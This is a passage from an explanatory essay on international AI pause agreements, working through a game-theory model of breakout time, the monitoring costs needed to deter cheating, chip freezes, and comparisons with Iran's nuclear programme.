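If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.3 percent a month, then

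T = ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 = 12 months

The follower was six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because as it gets closer it has less left to learn from the leader and has to do the rest through its own slower research. However, the 12-month figure is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, choosing the other values to reproduce it.

Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centres. The gap stays the same, but the follower could close it faster every month because it has more chips for a secret effort. It is as if Iran had kept its uranium stock at 300 kg while doubling its number of centrifuges every six months. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

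Catch-up time sets the response window because the leader has to detect the secret effort and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and Gan asks whether both governments would still pay for it. In the example, each government gets a value of 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats and gets caught in time also ends up with 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

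(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent

The shorter the window, the higher the monthly chance of detection must be to reach 32 percent, and the more the monitoring costs.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Chance of detection needed each month | Value of complying after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1 percent | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7 percent | 1.49 |
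| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4 percent | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2 percent | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5 percent | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window falls below 6.9 months, and complying becomes worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. After that, voluntary cooperation is no longer sustainable in the model, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

The month in which cooperation ends depends heavily on assumptions. Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on control of AI, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, cooperation could not start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If both countries had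 to do equal, verified amounts of safety research during the pause, complying would be safer and cooperation would last until month 25.5.

The model's standard for deterrence is also lenient. A 32 percent chance of detection in time meets it because cheating then brings no gain on average, but a secret effort would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A defence ministry might want the chance of success below 10 percent. Gan's formula would then require about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times what either government in the example would accept.

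The threat to restart also deters cheating only if the other country would carry it out, and racing might be so dangerous that it would rather let the cheat win. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that the threat is not credible for the first six months. It then becomes credible because safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, but it stops being credible again at month 10.4. The threat may therefore be hardest to believe when it comes from governments that take the danger most seriously.

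The finding that more chips shorten the window is more reliable than any of the dates, because it doesn't depend on how much the governments value each outcome. The researcher Tom Davidson made the same point about Plan A when he called its additional computing power "dry tinder", which a government could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the deal failed. If the number of chips stopped growing when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay constant at about 15 months.

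Freezing the chips would have a drawback, though, because a hidden programme matters less when there are more lawful chips. In Plan A, the lawful projects can stay far ahead of 500,000 hidden chips because they keep adding chips. The same hidden stock would matter more under a freeze, or under a treaty that dismantled most chips. Negotiators would have to decide whether they feared secret sites or declared ones more, as they did with Iran. A member of the AI Futures Project concedes that a version of the plan that mainly limited chips would be easier to enforce.

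### Rivals with no clear leader

The 12-month window also depends on the follower being much weaker at research than the leader. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Cooperation could not then start at the model's normal monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

If the two countries were equal in capability as well, catch-up time would be zero, because any secret progress would put the cheat ahead. The useful measure would then be how long the cheat needs to gain a decisive lead, and nobody knows how large that lead must be. In the model, cooperation never starts if a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress. It lasts until month 12.4 if the lead takes 12 months of such progress, and until month 22.8 if it takes 18.

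Gan's main example has a similar weakness. Gan counts the paused leader as defeated once the follower overtakes it. But in the same simulation, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader completes a planned 36-month pause. The leader catches up because the follower's own research is slow and the follower stops benefiting from diffusion once it is in front. A short lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before the leader recovered, for example by attacking the leader's computers.

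### Waiting near an AI limit

A state could probably stay near an AI limit without crossing it, as Iran did with weapons-grade uranium. It would train models up to the limit and test better methods in runs too small to need approval. It would also keep enough chips for a large run and prepare the code and data. Depending on the treaty, each step could be lawful, and together they would leave the state little to do if it decided to exceed the limit.

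Some of these stocks would be easier to control than others. Inspectors can count chips, which also wear out or become outdated within a few years. Inspectors could find an unreleased model if they had access to the right computers, but a copy fits on a few disks. A better training method may be kept in a few pages of notes or in the memory of the people who found it. It would also make every chip a state owned more useful, so a state that wanted to wait near a limit would do best to stockpile methods.

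Staying close to breakout would be less expensive for an AI power than it was for Iran, which endured years of sanctions for uranium it hardly used. Data centres earn money, and better methods make the lawful models cheaper to run. Any country with a large AI industry could break out whether it wanted to or not, so its position would be more like Japan's than Iran's. Other governments would have to judge its intentions, and they could infer little from its purchases of more chips.

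An AI option would be harder to bargain with than a nuclear one. Other governments knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, so they knew what it could threaten and what it could give up. A government with a secret training method could not describe its advantage precisely without revealing the method, which a rival could then use. Even if the government promised to stop using the method, its researchers would still know it.

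A company would find it harder than a state to wait within reach of breakout, because its government can send in police, seize its computers or withdraw its licence. A company that waits with its government's approval is a more serious problem, because the officials responsible for policing it would also want the option to break out.

Whether waiting would be stable depends on what the first side to cross the limit would gain. A first crude bomb would not have let Iran disarm Israel or the United States, so neither side had to act within hours of the other. If a lead of a few weeks in AI gave a decisive advantage, two countries waiting near the limit would each have reason to fear that the other was about to cross it. Going first might then seem safer than waiting, even to a government that preferred to keep the agreement. If the advantage took years to matter, both would have time to check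 ambiguous evidence before responding.

Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to keep rivals from racing. A government that saw a rival approaching dominance could corrupt the rival's training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. That threat might deter an open dash, but it could also make waiting dangerous, as it was for Iran. If an AI power's chips were visible but its methods were hidden, rivals could suspect it of preparing a dash, and it would find it hard to prove otherwise.

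### Distance to an unknown point

All these calculations need an end point, and the proposals use different ones. The September proposal measures the time to AI that improves itself or enables a biological attack. Plan A measures the time a secret programme would need to gain a decisive advantage, while Gan mostly measures the time to overtake a paused rival. A breakout time of two years in one proposal could therefore be six months or five years in another, even if both make the same assumptions about chips and models.

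Even if the parties agreed on an end point, they would still have to forecast how long it would take to reach. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's published estimates of how long AI would take to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts. The medians range from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so they differ by a factor of about four. Estimates of Iran's breakout time just before the June 2025 strikes differed by a factor of only about two.

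If the slow forecasts are right, an agreement would only be stricter than necessary. The danger is that progress could be much faster than the median forecast, and a safety margin protects against this only if someone can estimate how wrong the forecast might be. The September proposal's margin allows for the forecast to be wrong by a factor of about three. Its author chose that figure by judgment, and there is no record of past breakouts to check it against.

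An agreement would also need quantities that inspectors could check, like those in the Iran agreement. Negotiators would have to translate a two-year breakout time into a number of chips, a list of permitted models and limits on research. The members would have to renegotiate these terms each time a new method appeared, and the country with the most to lose could always argue that the danger was further away.
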